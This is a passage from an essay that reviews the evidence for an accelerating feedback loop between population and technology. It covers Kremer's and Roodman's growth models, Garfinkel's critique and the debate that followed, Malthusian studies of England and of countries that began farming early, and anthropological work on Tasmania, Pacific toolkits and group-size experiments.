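He used McEvedy and Jones for population and the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, which begin in AD 1. For 10,000 BC and earlier he assumed an income of $400 a year, and he filled most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His output series before 1500 is therefore largely the same population series that Kremer used, so it gives little independent support for the early part of the pattern.

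Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from figures that start in 10,000 BC and come once a decade after 1950. At that value, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, whereas in Kremer's simple model it would double the rate. When he added three older observations, or used yearly figures after 1950, B ranged from 0.43 to 0.63. Growth speeds up with size in all four versions. Starting from output in 2019, output in the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a standard error of eight years.

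Errors in the ancient figures barely affect the median year. Cutting the earliest figures to little more than a third of their value, with smaller cuts to later ones, moves it only to 2050. Raising them in the same proportions moves it to 2043. Fitting the model to population instead of output moves it much further, to 2175, presumably because of the fall in birth rates.

Most recorded values of gross world product lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the histories that Roodman simulated from 10,000 BC. This is a limited test of the model, because he fitted its parameters to the recorded history and because the simulated histories differ greatly in when growth takes off.

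The remaining errors in Roodman's model come in runs, which independent errors would be unlikely to do. Output was increasingly high relative to the model's predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and increasingly low from 1960 onwards. Roodman acknowledges that his model leaves much out.

The fitted curve reaches infinity 28 years after 2019. With B at 0.55, the formula for the time left until infinity implies that the world economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate of about 3 percent. Starting from 3 percent, the same exponent would put the date of infinity at around 2080.

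The model overpredicts because output is its only variable. It assumes that extra output strengthens the feedback loop equally in every century, but after the demographic transition extra output no longer brought extra people. Roodman knows that output can't become infinite, but he takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth make it look, and that it could either grow very fast or collapse.

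### How good are the early figures?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel traced the sources of Kremer's estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* So far as he can tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If so, 7 of the 18 periods in Kremer's series between 10,000 BC and 1500 rest on very little evidence.

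Garfinkel also argued that most of the series can't help decide the question. Everyone agrees that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, and every theory of that event tries to explain the rise. Only the feedback model requires growth to have been rising for thousands of years before, so the evidence that matters comes from before 1700, or perhaps before 1500. When he fitted the formula to McEvedy and Jones's figures up to 1700, his estimate of B had a range of about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which would mean exponential growth.

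We can see the problem by drawing three curves from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 425 million in 1500 and comparing them with Kremer's series at the dates in between.

| Year | Kremer's series (millions) | Exponential, B = 0 | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 30 | 11 | 7 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 154 | 47 | 18 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 231 | 87 | 29 |
| AD 1000 | 265 | 347 | 215 | 76 |

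No curve matches the whole series, which is closest to B = 1 in 5000 BC, to B = 0.5 in 1000 BC and to exponential growth in AD 1. The series looks more like a surge that followed the spread of farming and later weakened. The oldest figures support acceleration most, but they are also the least reliable.

Garfinkel then turned to radiocarbon records, which economists had rarely used. Archaeologists date charcoal, bones and seeds from many sites, and infer that more people lived in centuries that left more dated remains. The regional records often show a single period of fast growth, at a different time in each region. Researchers usually attribute this growth to the start of intensive farming. In China, population seems to have barely changed for thousands of years after farming arrived. Garfinkel considers these the best-grounded data available and thinks they conflict slightly with steady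 acceleration. But he gives about a one-in-three chance that they can't help to choose between the two views at all.

He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well as a long hyperbola, and that we know very little about growth before then.

### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to rely on, since a 50 percent error in the AD 1 population would spoil the comparison. With Kremer's numbers, population grew by 0.037 percent a year in the 10,000 years before AD 1 and by 0.061 percent a year in the 1,500 years after it. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, so growth slows instead of speeding up.

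Christiano thinks this removes only one piece of support for the hyperbola. Growth was certainly far slower before farming than after it, and it rose again after 1500, when the figures are better. He also pointed out that a model with three separate eras has a growth rate and a starting size to choose for each, so it should fit much better than a hyperbola even if it is wrong. He thinks historians' sense that there were distinct revolutions is the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures.

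Garfinkel replied that the figures after 1500 cannot distinguish between the two views, because a transition that took a few centuries to spread around the world would also look gradual. Maize and potatoes from the Americas boosted population in the same centuries, which makes the figures even harder to interpret. He gave more weight to history than Christiano did. Foragers could not build up fields, herds and tools as farmers could, and farmers depended on plants and muscles for nearly all their energy. It would be surprising if one equation with constant values described foragers, farmers and modern industry.

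Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something explains why they all changed together. This is a fair point against accounts that only list differences, but some economic historians connect them. In Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarizes it, growing trade led to high English wages, which together with cheap coal led to labor-saving machines.

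Roodman objected to how both sides judged fit. Any curve fits any data if the errors are unrestricted, so a model must specify what its errors look like. Kremer did test his errors, with only partly reassuring results. The Durbin-Watson statistic, a standard measure, is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated. It is 1.10 in Kremer's main regression, so errors in neighboring periods tended to have the same sign. Kremer thought a break in 200 BC might explain this.

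Garfinkel accepted Roodman's other complaint, that he had switched between testing whether B equals 1 and testing whether it is above zero. The difference matters because the range he found before 1700 stops just short of the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from the whole series. The early figures are therefore hard to reconcile with Kremer's exponent but are only weak evidence against a somewhat lower one. Garfinkel called the two accounts at least comparably plausible, and Christiano's forecast from history alone was "maybe, maybe not."

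### Growth as a few separate eras

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the alternative in numbers. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, combined DeLong's estimates of world output with newer figures for prehistoric population. This gave 54 data points over two million years. He then treated output as the sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate:

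Y(t) = a₁ · e^(g₁t) + a₂ · e^(g₂t) + …

A fast-growing economy can go unnoticed for a very long time because it starts out tiny. Once it overtakes the others, total growth rises to its rate and stays there until a faster-growing one overtakes it.

Four such terms fit best. Output doubled every 230,000 years among hunters, and every 860 years once farming dominated, from about 4700 BC. From 1730 it doubled every 58 years, and from 1903 every 15 years. The average error was 1.8 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But four terms require fitting eight numbers to the data, while a hyperbola requires only three. McEvedy and Jones's figure for AD 1 could easily be wrong by far more than 10 percent, so a difference of this size can't show which model is right.

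The 58-year era also has no obvious meaning. Hanson suspected that it only smoothed a transition from farming to industry that would otherwise have been too abrupt, so he tried a formula that lets one era blend into the next at an adjustable speed. Three eras were then enough to fit the data, with an average error of 1.7 percent and the same number of free values. But in this version industry doubles output every 6.3 years and only becomes the larger part of the economy in 2020, so world growth should have been climbing toward 11 percent a year. Output actually took about 19 years to double after 2000, slower than in either of Hanson's versions.

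Roodman objects that the sum, taken literally, implies that the seeds of industry already existed two million years ago and merely needed time to grow. It describes how fast the economy grows on a given date, but doesn't explain why an economy in a particular condition should grow at that rate. Hanson suggested a possible reason, which is that a new way of growing might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. Growth would then depend on size again, but through a series of thresholds rather than a smooth curve.

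Hanson's model does not use a hyperbola, but it also points to much faster growth. If the next era were as much faster than the industrial era as earlier eras were than their predecessors, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought such a change possible within a century. The estimate is based on only two or three earlier jumps, and the model does not explain what would cause another.

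### What the records can and cannot separate

The records rule out constant growth over the whole of history, since the growth rate has risen by far more than errors in the early figures could explain. Roodman's statistical test also firmly rejects a single exponential for output.

The records of population and output do not show whether growth was rising steadily between the spread of farming and about 1500. They are compatible with an acceleration with large shocks, a surge that faded, or slow growth with no pattern. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, relies on the feedback loop when he argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that this century may be the most important in history. But the blog's *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration.

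Income per person is hard to fit with any single smooth curve because it barely moved for thousands of years and then shot up. When Roodman fitted his model to it, income per person reached infinity by 6600 BC in the median simulation. The Malthusian explanation of the long flat period needs at least two variables, population and technology, but Roodman's model has only one.

Newer reconstructions have been of limited help. Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this is mostly because researchers adjusted one another's figures. Roodman found no sign of new information in HYDE, a database that climate researchers use, and its compilers put the uncertainty at 75 percent in AD 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BC. Historians have made more progress with income in Western Europe. For France, wage and price records, including those from the building of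 Chartres Cathedral, allow estimates back to 1280. Similar work on Britain and Holland has led several historians to see the Industrial Revolution as the continuation of trends from the late Middle Ages. This evidence counts against a sudden break around 1800, but it covers only a small part of the world and the last few centuries.

The figures for recent decades are good, and they show that growth has not kept accelerating. World population growth has fallen by more than half since the 1960s, and output growth has not risen. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages, so its percentage growth slows over time.

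Even perfect figures for population and output would not show what caused the speeding up. Kremer found that a variable growing exponentially with time could explain the growth rates as well as population did, though he could think of few economic quantities that had grown that way. If technological progress had sped up for some other reason and population had followed, the records would look the same. Testing the feedback loop therefore requires examining each link separately, beginning with whether better technology led to more people.

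## Did technology set the size of past populations?

Kremer assumed that better technology leads to more people, but did not test this. The Malthusian assumption predicts that a country with better technology or better land will have more people per square kilometer, but that they will be no richer than people elsewhere. The income prediction is the stricter test, since almost any theory would predict more people where farming is more productive.

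### Countries that took up farming early

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested both predictions for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They divided McEvedy and Jones's population figures by land area and took income per person from Maddison. They measured land quality by combining the share of land that can be farmed with data on soil and temperature.

The effect of technology on population was harder to measure because the feedback loop also runs the other way. A dense population may have better technology because it has more inventors, so the study had to use differences in technology that population had not caused. Its measure was the number of years since most people in a country's present territory began to live from settled farming. Early farmers could feed people who did not grow food, such as scribes and craftsmen, and countries with a longer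 history of farming still had more advanced writing, metalwork and transport in the year 1000.

Something else might still have caused both early farming and later density. The two economists therefore ran a second version of the analysis that used only the differences in farming dates predicted by the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region. The regions with the most such species were often not the most fertile ones once farming had spread, so the number of species should affect density in 1500 only by making farming start earlier.

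The table gives the percentage change associated with 1 percent more years since farming began.

| Year | Density, 128 to 147 countries | Density, predicted from wild species | Density, countries with income data | Income per person, same countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 3.46 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 1000 | 1.48 | 2.93 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 1500 | 1.09 | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.16 |

All the density effects are statistically significant, but none of the income effects are. Similarly, 1 percent higher land productivity was associated with 0.58 percent more people per square kilometer in 1500 but only 0.04 percent more income. Ashraf and Galor also found that countries whose technology advanced most between 1000 BC and AD 1 became denser over the next thousand years without becoming noticeably richer. This helps rule out permanent features of a country, such as its climate, as the explanation.

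The evidence on income is much thinner than the evidence on density. It covers only 26 to 31 countries, too few for the test with wild species, and income effects that are not significantly different from zero may still exist. The estimate for 1500 is 0.16, but it is compatible with an effect of up to about 0.43, a third of the density effect in the same countries. Giving populous countries more weight raised the estimate to 0.28, though it was still uncertain.

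The population figures may also be biased. Kremer suspected that McEvedy and Jones expected population to jump after a great invention. If so, they may have assigned more people to early farming countries. I would not put much weight on the exact sizes, but incomes clearly differed far less than densities did.

### Wages, births and deaths in England

Comparing countries doesn't show how long population took to respond. Most of the work on this question is about England, because it has wage records from the thirteenth century and good population estimates from about 1540.

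Crafts and Mills found in *From Malthus to Solow* (2009) that English real wages had no lasting trend until the end of the eighteenth century, as the Malthusian assumption predicts. But the changes in births and deaths that should have kept wages steady were mostly missing. Deaths did not rise when wages fell, and births stopped responding to wages in the middle of the seventeenth century. Crafts and Mills also found no sign that a larger English population improved technology. This is only weak evidence about the world as a whole, because England could use ideas from abroad.

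Crafts and Mills reached rather different results when they returned to the question in *The Race Between Population and Technology* (2020). They replaced day wages with new estimates of what workers earned in a year. According to the economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, who constructed the earnings estimates up to 1770, people worked fewer days after the Black Death and many more by the eighteenth century. A family's income could therefore rise while the daily wage stayed the same.

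With yearly earnings, a 10 percent rise in income raised the birth rate by about 9 percent and lowered the death rate by about 4 percent between 1570 and 1760, a stronger response than in the earlier paper. But earnings were no longer constant. They grew by about 0.45 percent a year after 1660, while the population rose from 5.3 million to 7.2 million by 1780. Crafts and Mills also estimated that population could grow by 0.4 percent a year before 1760, and 1.5 percent afterwards, without pushing wages down.

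### When technology began to improve

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English technology from 1250 to 1870 using mainly wages and population. In their simplest version, workers earn what an additional worker would add to output, so the wage is

W = (1 − γ) · A · L^(−γ)

with land again equal to 1. Anyone who knows W, L and γ can solve for A. To find γ, they compared the 1340s with the 1360s, since the Black Death killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. This gave 0.70. If population doubles and wages stay the same, technology must then have improved by about 62 percent, because that many additional workers would otherwise have pushed wages down.

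Population and wages in England changed a great deal before 1600 without much change in technology. The population halved between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose sharply. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. After that, England had more people at higher wages than the earlier relationship between the two implied.

In their preferred version, which adds tools and buildings and lets the share of land fall after 1760, technology did not grow before 1600. It then grew by 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The last figure depends heavily on how they treat land. If they hold its share constant, technology grows by 16 percent a decade in the early nineteenth century, because more growth is then needed to account for rising wages on increasingly crowded land. They argue that steam power ended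 much of the crowding, since coal replaced energy from fields and forests.

Growth most likely began in 1600. In the simplest version, the probability that it began before 1640 is 60 percent. *Puncturing the Malthus Delusion*, by Wallis, Colson and Chilosi, provides separate support by showing that the share of English workers in farming fell rapidly from the early seventeenth century.

Zero estimated growth in technology before 1600 does not really contradict the feedback loop. With γ at 0.70, Kremer's world population figures imply that technology improved by about 0.4 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues cannot exclude any rate between −1 and +1 percent a decade, so the growth the loop requires is too slow to detect even with England's unusually good records.

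### How long population took to catch up

Economists measure how fast population growth erodes a gain in income by the gain's half-life, the time until half the gain is gone. With a half-life of 116 years, a 10 percent gain shrinks to about 5 percent after 116 years and 2.5 percent after 232.

The half-life depends on how crowding lowers income and on how population growth responds to income. Write η (eta) for the second of these, so that

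population growth per decade = η · ln(y / ȳ)

Each decade, population then closes a fraction γη / (1 − k) of the gap between its actual size and the size it is heading for, where k is the share of output due to tools and buildings. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated η at 0.09 and γ at 0.49 when they allowed for changes in the number of days worked. With k at about 0.23, these estimates imply that population closes nearly 6 percent of the gap per decade. When the researchers assumed a constant number of days worked, η was only 0.03, and its range of uncertainty included zero.

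Other researchers' estimates of the speed of convergence differ by a factor of more than ten. In 2002, Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson estimated a half-life for England. Jakob Madsen and colleagues later studied 17 countries between 900 and 1870, and Deseau (2024), in *Speed of convergence in a Malthusian world*, compared nine European economies between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries.

| Estimate | Place | Half-life in years |
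|---|---|---|
| Lee and Anderson | England | 107 |
| Crafts and Mills, 2009 | England | 431 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, constant days worked | England | 354 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, changing days worked | England | 116 |
| Deseau | England | about 230 |
| Deseau | Sweden | 20 |
| Madsen and colleagues | 17 countries | 10 to 30 |

In an earlier version of the paper, Deseau (2023) argued that we should expect a slow response, because people adjust by marrying earlier or having more children, which takes generations. Deseau also objected that Madsen and colleagues had filled gaps in their data by interpolation. This is a reasonable criticism, but Crafts and Mills's newer results also point to a fast response. At roughly 30 births and 30 deaths a year per thousand people, their estimates for the years before 1760 imply that a 10 percent rise in earnings added about 0.4 percentage points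 to annual population growth. That is more than four times the response Bouscasse and colleagues found, and would make the half-life a few decades.

I think a century or so is the most defensible single figure for England, and that it can't be confidently applied to the whole world.

### Disease, marriage and land

Past populations also changed for reasons other than technology. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the Black Death reduced England's population by 32 percent, and that other adverse shocks continued until about 1500. England's population was therefore a very poor guide to its technology for two centuries.

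Customs help determine ȳ, the income at which population is stable. If people marry later, or more of them die in wars, births match deaths only at a higher income. With γ at one-third, raising ȳ by 10 percent reduces the population that a given technology supports by about 25 percent. Two countries with equally good technology can therefore differ greatly in population.

The English population boom after 1750 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Bouscasse and colleagues can explain most of the increase by rising incomes once they count the additional days worked. Crafts and Mills attribute the increase largely to earlier marriage and less epidemic disease, including the near-elimination of smallpox by vaccination. Part of the disagreement comes from the wage figures. Between 1780 and 1840, wages rose by 46.5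 percent in the figures Bouscasse and colleagues used, but by only 12 percent in those Crafts and Mills used. The smaller rise leaves much more of the population growth to be explained by other causes.

Garfinkel objects instead that Kremer's model probably exaggerates the role of innovation, even where farming did support more people. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* lists the likely main sources of growth in the farming era: people turned forest and grassland into fields, crops and animals spread and kept evolving, more farmers acquired draft animals, and farmers gradually improved their methods through practice.

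This matters because people can clear land without new ideas. If every new family can clear a field, land is not a fixed input, and population can grow at a constant percentage rate with the same technology. Growth then slows as the good land runs out, which could explain why the surge in Kremer's series after the spread of farming later faded.

The spread of known crops is easier to reconcile with the feedback loop between population and ideas. Somebody had to domesticate wheat before others could plant it, and knowing how to grow it is non-rival. But the pace at which crops spread depends more on how often people in different regions meet than on how many people are inventing.

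Ashraf and Galor's main measure, the length of a country's farming history, cannot separate the effect of technology from that of cleared land, because countries that farmed longer had more time both to invent things and to clear fields. Their results using an index of technology are more helpful, but long-settled countries tend to score highly on that index too. The link from farming to population is secure, but it is unclear how much of it came from new ideas.

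### What a slow response does to the loop

A weak response (a small η) does not by itself stop growth from speeding up. As in Kremer's fuller model, income rises until population growth keeps pace with technology. With a smaller η, income has to rise further before this happens.

If the English η of 0.09 held for the whole world, population growth of 0.06 percent a year, the rate in the first two centuries AD, would require an income about 7 percent above ȳ. Growth of 0.25 percent, the sixteenth-century rate, would require an income 32 percent above ȳ, and the 0.47 percent that the worked example gives for 1800 would require about 70 percent. The last figure is not far from DeLong's estimate that income nearly doubled by 1800.

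The delay matters when the pace of technological change shifts quickly. If technology starts to improve at a new steady rate, the resulting population growth reaches half its final rate after one half-life. Had nothing else changed in England after 1600, that would have happened around 1716 with a half-life of 116 years, and around 1954 with one of 354. Like the slow spread of ideas, this lag mattered little in the distant past, but by the eighteenth century it left considerably fewer people, and so fewer possible inventors, than the technology of the day could have supported. Income would also reach y*, the level beyond which births decline, at a smaller population than if population adjusted at once, so the loop would weaken earlier.

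The English estimates also affect the acceleration condition, through γ rather than η. Kremer thought one-third was a generous value for γ, but Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred estimate for the years before 1760 is 0.54. If λ is 1, this higher value means that growth speeds up only if φ is above about −0.85, rather than −2. An improvement in technology supports fewer additional people than Kremer supposed, so a smaller increase in the difficulty of finding ideas is enough to stop growth from accelerating.

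## Did larger isolated societies develop more technology?

The loop also requires that more people lead to better technology. Comparing large and small countries is a poor test of this, because a small country can use its neighbors' inventions. A fair test needs societies that had no contact for thousands of years, so that each relied only on its own inventors, and there are very few of these.

### Regions separated by rising seas

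Around 10,000 BC, melting ice at the end of the last ice age raised the sea level and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. From then until about 1500, the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania had almost no contact with one another, which Kremer uses as a natural experiment. Everyone still hunted and gathered when the seas rose, so Kremer assumes that the regions began with the same technology and the same number of people per square kilometer. Regions with more land would then have had more people, and therefore more inventors.

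In Kremer's model, the larger regions should have developed better technology, which would have let them feed more people per square kilometer.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
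| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and handled stone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

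There are 24 ways to rank four regions, so if size made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. Including Flinders Island makes it 1 in 120, but the island is weak evidence. At the starting density in Kremer's calculation, it would have had only about 20 people, who could have died out through bad luck without losing any skills.

The odds also assume that nothing else about a large region helps it develop technology. Larger landmasses tend to have more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, which Ashraf and Galor linked to earlier farming. The Old World's early start in farming could therefore explain its lead even if the number of inventors made no difference. Climate matters too. More than half of Australia is desert, and *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) cites research on 167 societies in which rainfall, frost, slope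 and the variety of habitats predict how densely hunter-gatherers live. With only four or five regions to compare, these explanations are almost impossible to separate.

### How well the predicted densities fit

To predict the densities, Kremer started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometer and chose the inventiveness of each person, δ, so that the Old World reached its actual density in 1500. At that starting density, the Old World had about 2.6 million people and the Americas had 1.2 million. Because growth in the model is hyperbolic, this difference in population leads to the Old World ending up 86 times as dense as the Americas.

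The model correctly predicts that density barely rose in Australia and Tasmania. Its prediction for the Americas is about six times too low, and most other estimates of the American population are higher than the one Kremer used, which would make the gap larger.

The calculation also requires an implausibly large δ. Each additional billion people would have to add 3.35 percentage points to the annual growth rate, more than six times the 0.524 points Kremer found in the historical series. With that δ, the Old World's population would have been growing by about 1.4 percent a year in 1500, when world population actually grew by about 0.25 percent, and would have become infinite around 1573. Kremer suggests that the population in 10,000 BC may have been 10 million, not 4 million, and that sub-Saharan Africa had too little contact with the rest of the Old World to count as part of it. With both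 changes, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

A weaker effect of population would also help. Suppose λ is 0.5 and φ is 1, so that twice as many people do only 41 percent more research. Repeating the calculation with these values gives the Americas a density of 0.22 and the Old World a growth rate of 0.2 percent a year in 1500, both fairly close to the record. Australia's calculated density is 0.059, more than twice the actual figure. These values make B 0.5, near the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from world output. But if φ were 1, growth should also have kept speeding up in modern times as the number of researchers rose, and it did not. The natural experiment is consistent with some feedback from population to technology, but it is a poor way to measure the strength of that feedback.

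### Tasmania's lost skills

In Kremer's model, a small isolated society progresses slowly but never goes backwards, as Tasmania may have done. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) notes in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more.

Tasmanians had once made some of the things they later lacked. Archaeologists have found bone tools there at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared around 3,500 years ago. Fish bones vanished from Tasmanian sites at about the same time, although fish had probably supplied a fifth of the meat people ate. Henrich acknowledges that the Tasmanians may never have fished,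 since the bones could have come from the stomachs of seals they butchered.

Henrich's explanation is that people learn a skill by copying the best practitioner they know, and most copies are worse than the original. In a large group, somebody will probably match or surpass the old expert, and the next generation can copy that person. In a small group there may be nobody good enough. If L is the number of people who learn from one another, the average skill changes in each generation by

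−a + b · (0.577 + ln L)

where a is how far learners typically fall short of the expert and b is how much their results vary. A skill survives if L is at least e^(a/b − 0.577). If a is seven times b, about 620 people are enough to keep the skill alive. If the skill is harder to copy and a is nine times b, it takes about 4,550. A society of a few thousand could therefore keep its simple skills and gradually lose its difficult ones. As in Lee's model, the number of people enters as a logarithm.

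Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that the Tasmanian record contradicts the claim that small, isolated populations lose complex technology. Bone points are the only things Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make.

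This is a strong objection to Henrich's account of Tasmania. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the rest of the critique in detail in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but left most of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. They did argue that one missing part can make a whole set of skills useless, since someone who can't make a bowstring has no reason to make arrows. The objection weakens Kremer's argument less, because if Tasmanians never had the boomerang or the spear-thrower, slow invention could explain their small toolkit without any loss of skills.

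Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people usually copy the best practitioner. In many small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and in a model where everyone does so, a larger population brings no benefit. Henrich and colleagues answer that this result holds only if nobody ever learns from anyone but their parents. If people copy the expert even occasionally, skills change more slowly, but the population needed to keep them is the same. They cite the Aka, foragers in central Africa, who say they learn most skills from their parents but learn to hunt elephants from great hunters.

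Henrich's formula has been tested once outside the laboratory, on women in Tonga who were learning a traditional weaving technique. The technique had impressed Captain Cook's expedition but later died out, and people then began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum piece. According to Henrich and colleagues, the learners' results were distributed as Henrich had assumed, and the estimates of a and b suggested that the skill could easily decline if the teachers were not good enough.

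### Counting tools

Anthropologists have compared toolkits across many societies because one island can't settle the question. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of first European contact, counting the kinds of tools and the working parts in each. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16. Islands with fewer people had fewer kinds of tools, and simpler ones.

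Islands suit this test because the sea limits contact. These islands also share an ocean and a way of getting food, so they differ less in land and climate than Kremer's regions do. But there are only ten cases, and the data set, according to RDocumentation, records contact with other islands only as "low" or "high."

Mark Collard and colleagues found a similar pattern among farmers and herders. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tool types across 40 groups and 39 percent of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The risk of running out of food made no difference once the analysis included population.

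*Tool use as adaptation* describes a study by Collard and colleagues that found the opposite among North American hunter-gatherers of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. Toolkits were richer where the environment was riskier. People who may starve if a hunt fails have good reason to make specialized tools, even if their group is small. This matters for the ideas feedback loop because people were hunter-gatherers for nearly all of the million years that Kremer studied.

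Critics rely heavily on the number of negative results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation, and only two supported population size. *Expanding the causal menu*, a 2024 review of explanations for human behavioral evolution, cites Collard's conclusion that more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support population size. But Henrich and colleagues point out that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no test. That leaves about three negative results and two positive ones, too few to settle the question by counting.

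Vaesen and colleagues add that neither positive study accounted for specialization. Larger societies have full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get better through practice, and this could explain their more complex tools without Henrich's mechanism. The distinction hardly matters for the feedback loop, because a larger population would still be causing the better technology.

### Experiments with groups of different sizes

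Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unmeasured contact, because the researchers decide who can learn from whom. Maxime Derex and colleagues ran the best-known one in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net. They then drew these tools in a computer game over 15 rounds, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After each round, players saw their teammates' designs and scores and could change their own. Most players' first designs were worse than the video's example. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 had matched or beaten it, with about equal results for the two group sizes.

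Smaller groups were also more likely to give up the net for the simpler arrowhead and lose the ability to make nets. Unlike the Tasmanian record, this is the kind of loss Henrich's model predicts.

But the results are in dispute. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments by four research teams that found a benefit from larger groups. But they concede that most of these experiments let participants combine ideas from several people, which Henrich's model does not include.

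In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants built paper planes after studying planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Only those who studied one person's planes improved over successive generations, perhaps because the others had too much to remember. Those who improved did so about as much as people who worked alone, so the experiment showed little benefit from learning from others. The laboratory evidence favors larger groups overall, but it comes from groups of at most 16 people working for a short time, and the benefit of larger groups levelled off at 8.

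### Contact between groups

Defenders of the population hypothesis argue that the hunter-gatherer studies measured the wrong population. Bands that visit, trade and marry into one another share ideas, so the relevant population is the whole network, which may be far larger than the group an anthropologist counted. Two bands of 500 people, one in a network of 20,000 and the other in a network of 5,000, could still have equally rich toolkits if environmental differences offset the difference in ideas.

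The reply is reasonable, but researchers have rarely measured these networks, and until they do, supporters of the population hypothesis can blame almost any negative result on unmeasured contact. Farmers and herders also trade with their neighbors, yet a simple head count did predict their toolkits. Derex and Mesoudi instead reconcile the findings by suggesting that risk determines how many tools people need, while population limits how many they can develop and maintain.

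Dow and Reed argue that estimates of world population before farming mostly multiply the inhabited area by the population densities of modern foragers. Growth in those estimates may therefore reflect people moving into new continents without any improvement in technology. Within particular regions, population often stayed flat for thousands of years or followed the climate. In Dow and Reed's model, foragers become expert at getting the foods they already use, and then progress stops. A better climate raises the population, which makes it worthwhile to try new foods, and techniques for getting them improve with practice. More people still lead to better technology, but only in bursts that begin when the climate improves.

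More contact isn't always better, because when everyone can copy everyone else, people tend to settle on the same solution and have fewer different ideas to combine. Derex and Mesoudi report that in models where people combine existing techniques, technology accumulates fastest when groups have moderate contact. *Greater than the sum of its parts* describes a model in which separate populations develop their own techniques. Migrants then bring these techniques together to produce new ones, some of which allow the population to grow.

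In Kremer's simple model, reuniting a divided world only restores the growth rate it would have had undivided. But if innovation depends on combining techniques, contact can also produce a burst of innovation, because isolated regions have built up different ideas. The regions in Kremer's natural experiment began to meet after 1492, just before the centuries when world population growth sped up most clearly, so some of that acceleration may have come from new contact rather than from population size.

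## Do more inventors and larger markets produce more innovation today?

Prehistory offers only a handful of isolated societies to compare, and they differed in more than population size. Modern evidence is much better because patents and journals record who had which idea and when, and because political upheavals have several times moved large groups of people to a new country for reasons unrelated to how inventive that country was.

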